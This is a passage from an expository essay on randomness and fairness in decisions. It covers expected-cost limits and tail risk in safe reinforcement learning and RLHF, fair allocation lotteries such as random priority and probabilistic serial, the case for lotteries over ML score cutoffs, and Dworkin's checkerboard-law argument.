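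But the limit in each episode is still on the expected total, as it was for Li and colleagues. An agent that has a 10% chance of drawing the risky policy at the start of each episode meets the limit in every episode, including those where it draws the risky policy. An agent that follows the risky policy in every tenth episode breaks the limit each time it does so. Over a thousand episodes, both agents follow the risky policy about 100 times. The draw doesn't make anyone safer, though it may be fairer to the people affected, since each of them faces the same 10% chance.

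A limit on every step would be too strict for some purposes. Kitamura and colleagues point out that a drone can safely use a lot of power for a moment, as long as its battery doesn't run out. For harms that an agent must avoid altogether, *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a positive limit on expected cost is the wrong objective, and aims instead for zero cost with high reliability.

### The worst tenth of runs

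A limit on the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, a measure called conditional value at risk, is stricter than a limit on the average over all runs but looser than a limit on every run. In the 10% lottery, the worst tenth are the runs with the risky policy, and their average cost is 1. Limiting that average to 0.1 would still permit a lottery, but the agent could follow the risky policy in only 1% of runs, and its expected reward would fall from 1 to 0.1.

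Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, used this measure to test five standard methods for training agents under a cost limit. In three simulated navigation tasks, a robot had to avoid hazards and keep its total cost per run to 25 or less. On one task, a method called CPO averaged a cost of 19, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139. The other four methods exceeded the limit even on average.

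Tetteh and Fleming ran each of these robots deterministically, and its runs differed because the task layout changed every time. Removing randomness from a policy therefore doesn't guarantee that each run will resemble the average.

As the researchers penalised cost more heavily in the navigation tasks, the robots all but stopped earning reward, yet their worst runs stayed far over the limit. In four tasks where a simulated body had to move without going too fast, several methods kept the worst runs within the limit and still performed well. Tetteh and Fleming suggest this is possible when runs that are both safe and successful are common. They acknowledge that the two groups of tasks differ in other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

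### Safe replies that make up for unsafe ones

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied a limit on expected harm to language models. One model scores each reply for harm, and the model writing the replies is trained to keep its average score below a threshold. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) show that very safe replies can then offset unsafe ones, which they call "safety compensation". Suppose a positive harm score means that a reply is unsafe, and a model's replies to two prompts score −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second reply is unsafe.

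Their remedy is to count every negative cost as zero, so that a very safe reply cannot offset an unsafe one. The two replies then average 2.5 and fail. They tested the idea on Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023. Training with the ordinary limit brought its average cost down to −12.5, but 9.4% of its replies were still unsafe according to the scoring model. The new method reduced this to 3.9%. GPT-4's ratings were stricter, but it also rated more replies as safe under the new method, 72% compared with 51%.

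*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defends limits on the average, arguing that enforcing a limit on every reply makes training brittle because the developer would have to control the worst of all possible replies. Even the method of Peng and colleagues works by penalising the average amount by which replies exceed the limit. But the difficulty of training against a strict limit doesn't justify judging the finished model by its average, because a developer can train on one measure and test on another.

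*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) describes a compromise that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Roughly, the trained model should be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost, so many very safe replies can't make up for an increase in very harmful ones.

### Scoring the average, or averaging the scores

The same choice arises when an agent has several objectives, such as the welfare of two users. Let R be the list of returns from one run, with one number for each user, and let f turn such a list into a single score. There are two ways to score a policy:

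- f(E[R]) averages each user's return over all possible runs, and then applies f.
- E[f(R)] applies f to the returns of each run, and then averages the scores.

Suppose f is the minimum, so the score is the lower of the two users' returns. The agent can give each user 4 for certain, or flip a fair coin to decide which one gets 10.

| | Average returns | f(E[R]) | Score of each run | E[f(R)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
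| Coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The coin flip scores higher on the first measure, 5 to 4, and lower on the second, 0 to 4. *AETDICE* (2026) gives a similar example using logarithms, in which an even mixture of two extreme actions is best on the first measure and the action between them is best on the second.

In *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) argue that the right measure depends on how often the agent will carry out the policy. Their example is a power station that emits pollution. If the rules cap its emissions over a year, clean days can offset dirty ones, so f(E[R]) is appropriate. If the station pays a fine for each day it exceeds a limit, each day's score matters, so E[f(R)] is appropriate. They would also use E[f(R)] for a patient with only one chance to choose a treatment.

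Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, choose E[f(R)], the average of the episodes' fairness scores, over f(E[R]), the fairness score of the average rewards, because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode. But for one common fairness score, the geometric mean, they prove that even approximating the best policy under E[f(R)] is computationally intractable in general, whereas an agent can optimise f(E[R]) efficiently.

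*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) discusses a third possibility, applying f at every step within a run and adding up the scores. Suppose a run has two steps and gives the users (10, 0) and then (0, 10). The minimum of their totals is 10, but the minimum at each step is 0. Comparing totals is right if the users are taking turns to choose a dessert, but not if both need oxygen at every step.

### Which measure makes mixing harmless?

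If the agent draws one policy and follows it for the whole run, E[f(R)] behaves like expected utility, so a lottery between acceptable policies is always acceptable. Under f(E[R]), such a lottery can be unacceptable. Hayes and colleagues use f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² in one example. With this f, policies with returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10) each score 100, but a coin flip between them has average returns of (5, 5) and scores only 50. If the threshold is 80, the coin flip is unacceptable even though both policies are acceptable.

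That verdict is sometimes reasonable. Suppose the two numbers are days of work on two bridges that each need 1,000 days, and there will be 100 runs. Always choosing the first bridge finishes it, while flipping a coin each time leaves both half built. But if one run of 10 days finishes a bridge, the coin always finishes one, and f(E[R]) penalises it for leaving two half-built bridges, which can't happen.

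People usually measure fairness with concave functions, which have the opposite shape. For these functions, the score of an average, f(E[R]), is never below the average of the scores, E[f(R)].

Siddique, Li and Cao prove in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that under a concave measure of fairness, some stochastic policy scores at least as well as the best deterministic one. Their main measure sorts the users' returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, (10, 0) scores 3 and (4, 4) scores 4, while a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) scores 5 because its average returns are (5, 5).

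The result assumes that we score a policy by f(E[R]), which applies f to the average over runs. The best stochastic policy is then at least as good as the best deterministic one, because deterministic policies are a special case of stochastic ones. The coin flip shows that a stochastic policy can be strictly better. If we instead score each run separately, the coin flip gets 3 and the sure (4, 4) is better.

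Siddique and colleagues tested their methods on three simulated problems, and the version with stochastic policies had the highest fairness scores. One problem was to manage sea otters and the abalone they eat, and fairness meant a balance between the two populations. f(E[R]) would not rule out a policy that let the otters die out in half of all runs and the abalone in the other half, because the average populations could still be balanced.

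An agent that will face the same choice many times can also keep a record of past returns. Siddique and colleagues give an example in which the first user already has 10 and the second has nothing. Giving 10 to the second user is then fairer than giving 5 to each, because it brings both users to 10. An agent that ignored past returns would judge the even split fairer. An agent that takes turns in this way can give each user an average of 5 per run without flipping a coin.

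### A million runs and one draw

Over many runs, f(E[R]) is a sensible measure only if each run makes its own random draw. If a thousand runs all use the result of one coin flip, one user gets 10 every time and the other gets nothing.

Suppose a million people each use an AI system once, and each has a 0.001 chance of suffering a serious failure. The expected number of failures is 1,000 whether or not the failures are independent, but the actual number can be very different.

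| | Separate draws | One shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures in 95% of cases | About 940 to 1,060 | None |
| Chance of no failures | Practically zero | 99.9% |
| Chance of a million failures | Practically zero | 0.1% |

Real systems usually fall between these extremes. Copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same flaws, but their users ask different things. Even a weak correlation has a large effect at this scale. If any two runs have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of failures rises from about 32 to about 3,200.

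A limit on expected failures can't distinguish the two columns of the table. One argument against distinguishing them starts from the Pareto principle, which Harsanyi used in his theorem. Each person faces the same risk either way and has no reason to prefer separate draws, so a planner who respects their preferences has no reason either. If she paid to separate the draws, she would be spending money without improving anyone's prospects.

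This argument assumes that a failure is equally bad for its victim whatever happens to everyone else, which is often false. Hospitals could probably treat 1,000 people spread across a country, but not a million at once. Each person's chance of a failure is the same whether the draws are shared or separate, but the failure is worse when everyone shares the draw. In such cases the Pareto principle favours separate draws, because they are better for every person.

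If the harm to each victim is fixed, the disagreement is harder to settle. Someone who most wants to avoid a huge disaster will choose separate draws and accept that about 1,000 people will almost certainly suffer. Someone who most wants nobody to suffer will choose the shared draw, as will someone who cares about ex post equality, since everyone then fares alike. If the million people are an entire community, a shared draw also endangers things that outlast any one member, such as the community's language and future generations. A planner who cares about these has a reason to separate the draws that doesn't depend on any individual's risk.

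The timing of the runs also matters. With separate draws, the first 10,000 users would suffer about ten failures, and the developer could withdraw the system before the other 990,000 used it. With a shared draw, the first run reveals the result for everyone. If the developer waits for that result before continuing, the worst case is one failure instead of a million, so a shared draw becomes safer. If all the runs start at once, the developer has no chance to stop after the first failure.

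Testing before release raises a similar issue. Ten thousand test runs would probably reveal a failure rate of 0.001 if each run made a separate draw, but would almost certainly show no failures if all the runs shared one draw. The absence of failures is reassuring if the released system keeps the draw that the developer tested. If an update makes a new draw for every copy, the earlier tests provide almost no evidence about the new risk.

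## Algorithms that allocate scarce goods: thresholds, lotteries and guarantees

A lottery can meet a limit on average even though one of its outcomes breaks it. Conversely, when people share out scarce goods, every outcome of a lottery can be efficient even though everyone would prefer a different lottery. An outcome is efficient if no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

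### Four students and four schools

*A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) gives an example with four people and four goods. Suppose the people are students and the goods are the last place at each of four schools.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | North | South | East | West |
| Carol and Dan | South | North | West | East |

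Under random priority, a computer puts the students in random order, and each in turn takes the place she likes best among those left. *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (2025) mentions that Amsterdam assigns students to secondary schools this way. The outcome is always efficient, because the first student has her favourite school, the second could do better only by taking the first student's place, and so on.

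Ann is equally likely to choose first, second, third or last. If she chooses first, she takes North. If she chooses second, she takes North unless Bob went first, in which case she takes South. The first two students always take North and South between them, so if she chooses third, she takes East. If she chooses last, she gets East unless Bob was third and took it, in which case she gets West. Adding up these chances gives the first row of the table.

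| Ann's chance of | North | South | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Two coins | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the second row, one coin flip decides which of Ann and Bob goes to North and which to East, and another decides which of Carol and Dan goes to South and which to West. Ann's chance of her favourite school rises from 5/12 to 6/12, her chance of getting one of her top two stays at 6/12, and she no longer risks her last choice. Given her ranking, she therefore prefers the coin flips no matter how much more she likes one school than another, and so do the other three students.

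Random priority does worse because two students with the same ranking sometimes get the first two choices. If Ann chooses first and Bob second, Bob goes to South, although he would prefer North. If Carol chooses first and Dan second, Dan goes to North, although he would prefer South. Bob and Dan would like to swap these places. They can't do so after the draw, because only one of these outcomes can happen, but before the draw Bob could trade his chance of South for Dan's chance of North.

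A lottery is ex post efficient if each of its outcomes is efficient. It is ex ante efficient if no other lottery would be better for someone without being worse for someone else. Random priority is ex post efficient but not always ex ante efficient.

### A coin flip between two efficient options

A single coin flip can cause the same problem. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy, 2022) gives an example in which five people must choose one of four options, and each person either approves of an option or doesn't.

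| Option | People who approve |
|---|---|
| a | 1, 3, 4 |
| b | 2, 5 |
| c | 1, 5 |
| d | 2, 3 |

Options c and d are both efficient, because c is the only option that pleases both person 1 and person 5, and d is the only one that pleases both person 2 and person 3. A coin flip between c and d gives these four people an even chance of an option they approve of, but gives person 4 no chance. A coin flip between a and b gives all five people an even chance, so the flip between c and d is inefficient even though both of its options are efficient.

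This is consistent with the proof that mixing is harmless, because that proof assumed a single evaluator. Echenique and colleagues use the economist Gabriel Carroll's theorem that a lottery is ex ante efficient exactly when we can assign numbers to everyone's preferences so that all of the lottery's outcomes tie for the highest total. Option c has the highest total if we give the most weight to the approval of persons 1 and 5, and d has it if we give the most weight to the approval of persons 2 and 3. But c and d can't tie for the highest total. Their totals together count everyone except person 4, while the totals for a and b together count all five people, so a or b must have a higher total than at least one of c and d.

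### Why cities still use random priority

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed an ex ante efficient method called probabilistic serial. Hashimoto, Hirata and colleagues (2014), in *Two axiomatic approaches to the probabilistic serial mechanism*, describe it as people eating the goods. Everyone starts eating her favourite good at the same speed, and moves to her next favourite when it runs out. The fraction of a good she eats is her chance of getting it. In the school example, Ann and Bob each eat half of North while Carol and Dan each eat half of South. Ann and Bob then share East, and Carol and Dan share West, so everyone has the same chances as with the two coins.

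Under random priority, nobody can gain by misreporting their ranking, which isn't always true of probabilistic serial. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that no method can be fair, ex ante efficient and completely safe from misreporting. This conflict matters less when there are many identical copies of each good. Hashimoto and colleagues cite results that, with enough copies, nobody gains by misreporting under probabilistic serial, and that the chances the two methods give converge as the number of copies grows. A city with hundreds of places at each school probably loses little efficiency by using random priority, but the loss can persist in large problems where every good is unique.

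### Envy before and after the draw

A lottery can also be fair before the draw and very unfair afterwards. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. If two heirs toss a coin for a whole estate, neither envies the other's chances, but one ends up with everything.

In *Best of Both Worlds*, Aziz, Freeman and colleagues construct lotteries that are envy-free before the draw (ex ante) and nearly envy-free after it (ex post). Often no outcome can be completely envy-free, for example when two people want the same single good. Their weaker standard is envy-freeness up to one good, which means any envy disappears if we ignore one good in the other person's share.

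Suppose Ann and Bob inherit four things, which they value as follows.

| | Painting | Clock | Rug | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Bob | 90 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The method begins with simultaneous eating. Ann and Bob each eat half of the painting, then Ann eats the clock while Bob eats the rug, and finally they share the lamp. We then divide the meal into rounds in which each person eats a total of one good. In the first round, Ann eats half of the painting and half of the clock. In the second, she eats the rest of the clock and half of the lamp.

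The last step is to turn these fractions into a lottery that gives each person one whole good per round, with her chance of getting each good equal to the fraction of it she ate in that round. A theorem of Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann guarantees that such a lottery exists, and in this case one coin is enough to run it.

| | Ann gets | Bob gets | Ann's value for her own share and Bob's | Bob's value for his own share and Ann's |
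|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Painting, clock | Rug, lamp | 85 and 15 | 7 and 93 |
| Tails | Clock, lamp | Painting, rug | 30 and 70 | 95 and 5 |
| Average | | | 57.5 and 42.5 | 51 and 49 |

On average, Ann and Bob each value their own share more than the other's. The guarantee for each outcome follows from the order of eating. Ann likes the good she gets in one round at least as much as any good Bob gets in a later round, because otherwise she would have eaten that later good first. Her first good therefore makes up for his second, her second for his third, and so on. Only his first good is left over, and the standard allows one good to be left out of the comparison.

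An allocation can meet this standard and still leave someone with a large loss. On heads, Bob gets things he values at 7 while Ann has things he values at 93, but most of the difference is the painting, which the standard ignores. With a single kidney, the standard rules out nothing, because if Ann gets the kidney and we ignore it, Bob has nothing to envy. The guarantee is most useful when people are dividing many goods of similar value.

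### Guarantees that conflict

Aziz and colleagues also prove that some guarantees cannot hold together. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a laptop and three identical tablets. Ann values the laptop at 7 and each tablet at 1, while Bob values the laptop at 4 and each tablet at 2. We want a lottery with three properties:

- Ex ante, it is envy-free for any values that fit the two rankings.
- Each outcome is envy-free up to one good.
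- Each outcome is efficient.

Both rank the laptop first, so each must have an even chance of getting it. Whenever Bob gets it, Ann must get at least two tablets, or she would envy him by more than one good. But she would be better off trading him two tablets for the laptop, and he would be no worse off. The outcome is therefore inefficient, so no lottery has all three properties.

A method that uses only people's rankings can't avoid this conflict. Aziz and colleagues left open whether a method that uses people's actual values could always avoid it, but they showed that no such method can if every outcome must be so efficient that nobody could gain by trading fractions of goods.

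Ex ante efficiency can conflict with the first property alone. Suppose there are two goods, which Ann values at 1 and 2 and Bob at 1 and 3. Since they rank the goods the same way, the first property requires that each have an even chance of each good, for an average of 1.5 to Ann and 2 to Bob. If Ann instead gets the first good for certain and the second with probability ⅓, and Bob gets the second otherwise, she averages 1⅔ and he still averages 2, so the even chances were not ex ante efficient. But Ann would envy Bob under the new lottery if she cared only about the second good, so it is not envy-free for every set of values that fits the rankings.

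Aziz and colleagues give a second method that is efficient and envy-free ex ante, judged by people's actual values, but its guarantee for each outcome is weaker. To remove Ann's envy, we may have to take one good out of Bob's share and also add one to hers.

### Goods that arrive one at a time

These methods require all the goods to be known in advance. But a food bank may have to give away each donation as it arrives, without knowing what will come next. In *Randomized Online Fair Division*, Chen and Long (2026) ask how much randomness helps in this setting.

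Randomisation doesn't help an algorithm guarantee fairness in every outcome. Suppose a randomised algorithm guarantees some level of fairness whatever it draws. We can replace it with a deterministic algorithm that gives each good to the first person on a fixed list who had any chance of getting it. The result is always one of the outcomes the randomised algorithm could have produced, so it has the same guarantee. Earlier work had shown that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of several standard measures of fairness, including envy-freeness up to one good, so no randomised algorithm can guarantee this in every outcome either.

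Randomness can still make a fair outcome likely. One measure of fairness adds one good a person did not get to her share, then compares the result with an equal share of the total. Chen and Long's algorithm gives everyone at least about 38% of an equal share by this measure, with high probability when there are many people. If the food bank instead gave each good to a random person independently, the expected fraction for the worst-off person would shrink towards zero as the number of people grew. Their algorithm does better by linking its draws. It groups goods by roughly how much each person values them, and each person accepts exactly one out of every fixed number of similar goods that reach her.

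The prospects are worse for envy. With two people, no algorithm can guarantee even a small fixed fraction of envy-freeness up to one good with a probability above 75%, and this ceiling falls towards 50% as the number of people grows. A food bank that needs a guarantee for every outcome would have to know more about future donations or wait before giving some of them away.

### Replacing a cutoff with a lottery

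The methods described so far start from what people want. Many AI systems start from a score, such as how likely an applicant is to succeed in a job, and give the good to everyone above a cutoff. Jain, Creel and Wilson argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that these systems should often hold a lottery instead.

Their two main reasons are Broome's view that everyone with a claim should have a chance, and the uncertainty of scores. In a standard dataset for predicting income, 95% of people have the same recorded features as at least one person with a high income and at least one with a low income. Two equally accurate models can also disagree about the same person, so whether she gets the good may depend on which model someone happened to train.

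A lottery weighted by score is open to Hooker's objection about very unequal claims, so Jain and colleagues also propose a partial lottery. If 1,000 people apply for 250 places, for instance, the top 125 get places outright, the next 250 enter a weighted lottery for the other 125, and the remaining 625 get nothing.

The partial lottery reduces the arbitrariness of a cutoff without removing it. With a single cutoff, the person ranked 250th gets a place and the person ranked 251st has no chance. With the partial lottery, the chance of a place drops from 100% to about 50% after the 125th person, and from about 50% to zero after the 375th. A tiny difference in scores can therefore lower someone's chance by only about half as much, but this can happen at two points in the ranking instead of one.

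Jain and colleagues tested their proposals on Swiss records from 2003. They tried to choose the quarter of unemployed people most likely to remain out of work for at least a year without help. Of the people the models ranked highest, 63.3% did remain out of work that long. When the researchers drew half of the places by lottery near the cutoff, that share fell by only 0.8 percentage points. For every 1,000 places, about eight more would go to people who would have found work within a year anyway.

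They also tried directing the lottery at people whose scores were unstable. They trained 11 models on different random halves of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter got a place, and a lottery distributed the other places, with weights based on how many models had ranked a person that highly. With one type of model, this randomised 32% of the places and reduced the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%. Randomising the same number of places near the cutoff instead reduced it to 63.7%. With a less stable type of model, the lottery covered 74% of the places and the success rate fell more, from 62.9% to 61.5%.

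Jain and colleagues suggest that the apparent loss may sometimes be an illusion, because the scores were never as precise as they looked. Imprecise scores can explain why the loss is small, but not why it would be zero. These success rates came from what happened to people, so on these records the cutoff did identify slightly more of those who needed help.

Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their argument, because defendants are not competing for a limited number of acquittals. A court should judge each defendant on the evidence, and a random verdict would be unfair even if everyone had the same odds. They also reject the idea that human inconsistency already provides enough randomness, since biased decision-makers make more mistakes about some groups than others.

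### The applicant whom everyone rejects

The case for chance is stronger when many organisations use the same system. Suppose ten employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they all use the same ranking, 75% of the applicants get no interviews and 25% get ten each. If each employer instead holds its own lottery, with an equal chance for every applicant, only about 6% get no interviews. The total number of interviews is the same, but an applicant usually gains more from her first interview than from her tenth.

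Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that this kind of exclusion is the real moral problem with arbitrary algorithms. They imagine a manager who interviews only applicants with purple shoelaces. This is a poor way to find good staff, but they think one such decision generally wrongs nobody, because employers don't owe applicants a sensible hiring process. If every employer uses the shoelace rule, however, someone with brown shoelaces loses access to a whole field of work, a serious harm that needs a justification. There is none here, because the rule doesn't even serve the employers.

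An employer could reply that an accurate algorithm justifies rejecting the same applicant everywhere. If she really can't do the job, ten employers are each right to reject her. Creel and Hellman accept that a sensible rule has some justification that an arbitrary one lacks, but they find excluding someone everywhere troubling in either case. The employer's reply is much weaker near the cutoff, where the model barely distinguishes between applicants.

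In simulations by Jain and colleagues with three or more decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered expected success by about 2% cut the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%. This only works if the organisations run separate lotteries. If all ten employers buy one system that holds a single lottery and sends them the same results, 75% of applicants still get no interviews. Employers could also reduce the share of people rejected everywhere without a lottery by using different criteria, so that a person who scores badly on one has a chance on another.

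### Is a cutoff ever fair?

Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, makes a more general case against cutoffs. She accepts Broome's principle of proportional claims, under which a cutoff is fair only if everyone above it has an equally strong claim and everyone below it has none. A university could meet this condition if every applicant who passes an exam is equally entitled to a place. It could then hold an equal lottery among those who pass. A bank that lends to anyone with a credit score of at least 620 probably doesn't meet it, because someone with 619 is almost as creditworthy as someone with 621.

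Most philosophers who write about lotteries think the strongest claim should win and a lottery should only break ties. Vredenburgh replies that this is most convincing for a single decision. She describes a patient with moderate kidney disease in a country where kidneys are scarce and every hospital gives priority to severe cases. He would benefit a great deal from a transplant, but he will never be among the sickest, so he has no chance of getting one. If a different and equally reasonable rule would have favoured him, he can object that the choice between them was arbitrary.

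She then asks which procedure nobody could reasonably reject. People below a cutoff can object that they have no chance. In an equal lottery, people with stronger claims can object that the institution promised to take their qualifications or needs into account. A weighted lottery partly meets both objections, since everyone with a claim has a chance and people with stronger claims get better odds.

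A patient with severe kidney disease could still object to the weighted lottery. When a patient with moderate disease wins, someone sicker goes without, and it's hard to see why the arbitrariness of the rules should matter more to the sicker patient than her illness. Vredenburgh's argument does not settle this objection, because she treats fairness as only one reason among others, which the total good can outweigh.

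Very weak claims cause another problem, which Vredenburgh illustrates with jobs in an orchestra. Suppose one trained violinist has a claim of 100, and 1,000 people who can't play have a claim of 1 each because they dream of playing. The violinist's chance in a weighted lottery is 100/1,100, or about 9%. She answers that most people don't need this particular job to pursue their plans, so they have no such claim. When they do have one, she allows a lottery to exclude very small claims for the sake of the overall good. This is sensible, but it brings back a cutoff at the bottom of the scale.

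### Treatment by chance

The philosopher Sune Holm applies a similar idea to medicine in *Fair by chance?* (2026). Some costly treatments, such as immunotherapy, work for only a small proportion of patients, and an algorithm can estimate each patient's probability of responding. A hospital would normally treat everyone whose probability is above some threshold. Holm argues that a patient's chance of getting the treatment should instead equal her probability of responding, so a patient with a 20% probability of responding would have a 20% chance of treatment.

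Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients have a 60% probability of responding and another 100 have a 20% probability. Holm's rule treats an average of 80 patients. The table compares this rule with treating 80 of the patients who have a 60% probability.

| | Treated, score of 60% | Treated, score of 20% | Patients expected to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 80 | 0 | 48 |
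| Chance equal to score | 60 | 20 | 40 |

Under Holm's rule, eight fewer patients respond to treatment. Holm accepts that the treatment may not go to those who would respond best. Low-scoring patients gain a chance of treatment, but only four of the 20 who get it are likely to benefit. If a patient's claim is to get better, each low-scoring patient has gained only a 4% chance of that.

Holm's rule does have a practical advantage, because the hospital can draw for each patient as she arrives. An ordinary lottery needs a group of people to draw from. *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources for drugs*, which discusses rare diseases, points out that waiting to assemble a group gives more people a chance but lets some of those already waiting get worse. Under Holm's rule, though, the hospital can't know in advance how many treatments it will need, and if it has too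 few, it has to lower everyone's chances.

### Does an error rate give anyone a chance?

Holm used Broome's theory to defend algorithms that make errors at the same rate in different groups. He reasoned that if innocent people in two groups are equally likely to be wrongly flagged as future criminals, they have equal chances. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that a group's error rate isn't any individual member's chance of being misclassified. Suppose a deterministic algorithm wrongly flags 10% of the innocent people in each group. Each person's data settles the result, so an innocent person's chance of being wrongly flagged is either 0 or 1. Equal error rates therefore don't make a deterministic algorithm a fair lottery.

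But a computer's random numbers usually come from a fixed calculation too, so the same reasoning seems to rule out most computer lotteries. Castro, in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, suggests a different test. Suppose the winner of a kidney lottery has friends at the hospital. The lottery was fair in this respect if the losers would still have lost if they had been the ones with friends there. On this view, people can have fair chances even if the result was settled in advance, provided it doesn't depend on things irrelevant to their claims.

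Castro's test is easier for a hospital to satisfy than Vredenburgh's requirement that everyone have an objective chance. It may also allow some deterministic rules that she would reject. For example, a hospital could scramble the patients' record numbers and give the kidney to the patient with the lower result. This rule would involve no chance, but it would pass Castro's test as long as nobody could predict or influence the numbers.

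### One decision or many

In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, Singh, Kempe and Joachims propose that if Ann is at least as good as Bob with probability 70%, a fair system should treat her at least as well as him at least 70% of the time. Always ranking Ann first would treat a 70% probability as a certainty. One way to follow the rule is to draw a possible level of merit for each candidate, based on the evidence, and rank the candidates by these draws.

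The rule can make recommendations much worse. Suppose a job site knows that one candidate has a merit of 1, and that one of 100 other candidates is very slightly better while the other 99 have no merit, but it can't tell which is which. Each of the 100 has a 1% probability of being the best, so the rule requires the site to recommend each of them 1% of the time and never to recommend the candidate it knows to be good. The expected merit of its recommendation falls from 1 to about 0.01. Singh and colleagues see a benefit in this, because it gives the site a strong incentive to learn more about the 100 candidates, but until the site does so, its recommendations are almost useless to employers.

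A relaxed version of their rule requires only a chosen fraction of each candidate's fair chance. At a 2020 conference, Singh and colleagues gave half the users of a paper recommendation system fairer rankings, and found that this made the recommendations little worse for users. The stakes there are low, and the system can rank the same papers many times. If two equally good papers compete for the top position in 100 separate draws, each will usually get it between 40 and 60 times, so the results are roughly equal as well as the chances.

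When two people compete for one job, there is a single draw, and the loser has no later draw to make up for it. She also can't check that the employer drew at random. An employer who favours his nephew across 100 appointments leaves a statistical pattern, but one who hires his nephew once can claim he tossed a coin. Singh and colleagues think a coin toss is still fairer than an arbitrary rule when candidates are practically indistinguishable. Hiring someone with an average grade of 3.91 over someone with 3.90 is close to breaking a tie at random, but it gives the employer a reason he can present to the loser. A coin toss would be as easy to defend only if both candidates could watch it.

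## Like cases treated differently: principle, reasons and arbitrariness

An employer who hires by grades can show a rejected applicant the grades. But a rule can be easy to check and still give people no good reason for the result. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin based an argument on such a rule in *Law's Empire* (1986). He imagined a society in which half the people believe that abortion is always wrong and the other half believe that women always have a right to it. The legislature reflects this split by allowing abortion for women born in odd-numbered years and forbidding it for those born in even-numbered years. Dworkin called this a checkerboard law.

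Suppose 100 women want an abortion, half of them born in even years. The table counts the injustices that each side would see.

| | Opponents of abortion | Supporters of abortion rights |
|---|---|---|
| Ban for everyone | 0 | 100 |
| Permission for everyone | 100 | 0 |
| Checkerboard law | 50 | 50 |

The checkerboard gives each side half of what it wants, so a side that expects to lose the vote has a reason to prefer it. Yet Dworkin thought that most people would recoil from it. Many of them would accept losing an ordinary vote if the winning law applied to everyone, but they would not accept a law that treats some people one way and the rest the other.

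### Dworkin's explanation

In *Foolish Consistency*, Peters reconstructs how Dworkin ruled out the more obvious explanations of what is wrong with a checkerboard law. The law isn't politically unfair, because it gives each half of the public equal influence. Dworkin didn't think justice forbids it either. If we can free only some of a tyrant's prisoners, we shouldn't leave them all imprisoned just because luck would decide who gets out. Nor is the problem that legislators would have to vote for something they believe is unjust, since people would dislike the law just as much if a computer had compiled it from opinion polls.

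Dworkin inferred that people must care about a further value, integrity, just as astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from the orbits of other planets before anyone had found it. Integrity requires a government to act on one coherent set of principles, even when its citizens disagree about which principles are right. If a government lets one woman have an abortion and stops the next, it must hold that women have a right to abortion to justify the first decision and deny that right to justify the second. A law that permits abortion only to save the mother's life also treats women differently, but a single principle can explain the difference.

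Dworkin's argument that a government must be coherent in this way depends on a long chain of conditions, which Waldron (2019) traces in *The Rise and Decline of Integrity*. Roughly, a state may use force legitimately only if its citizens form a genuine community, and they form one only if the principles behind past decisions also govern new ones. Waldron finds gaps in this argument but thinks it contains important ideas, including a kind of respect for people with whom we disagree. Dworkin himself said less and less about it, and *Justice for Hedgehogs*, his large synthesis of 2011, barely mentions political integrity.

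### Is the checkerboard simply unjust?

Dworkin's critics mostly agree that the checkerboard law is bad, but deny that we need a new value to explain why. *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?* (Marmor 2004) gives the simplest explanation, that the law draws a distinction without a good reason. A minimum voting age is also arbitrary in that nothing favours the exact day chosen over the next, but there is a good reason to have a cut-off. There is no such reason in the abortion case.

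Peters develops a similar thought into a theory that justice depends on the reasons for a decision as well as its result. A woman's year of birth has nothing to do with whether she should be able to have an abortion, so the law treats every woman unjustly, including those who get the right result.

To test whether inconsistency is wrong in itself, Peters looks for cases where it does no injustice. If the president had the White House painted in two clashing shades of white, it would be ugly, but nobody would call it immoral. People's reactions also seem to depend on what is at stake. If a government settled a dispute about hunting by giving licences to randomly chosen people, most of us would mind much less than we mind the abortion law. We would expect this if the real objection were to injustice.

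Peters's explanation is incomplete. He allows that the total injustice may be smaller under a checkerboard than under the wrong law for everyone, because getting the right result for a bad reason may be less unjust than getting the wrong result. If so, a side facing defeat should still prefer the checkerboard. If some people would rather lose the vote than accept it, they must object to something more than the injustice done to each woman, and one candidate is a violation of Dworkin's idea of integrity.

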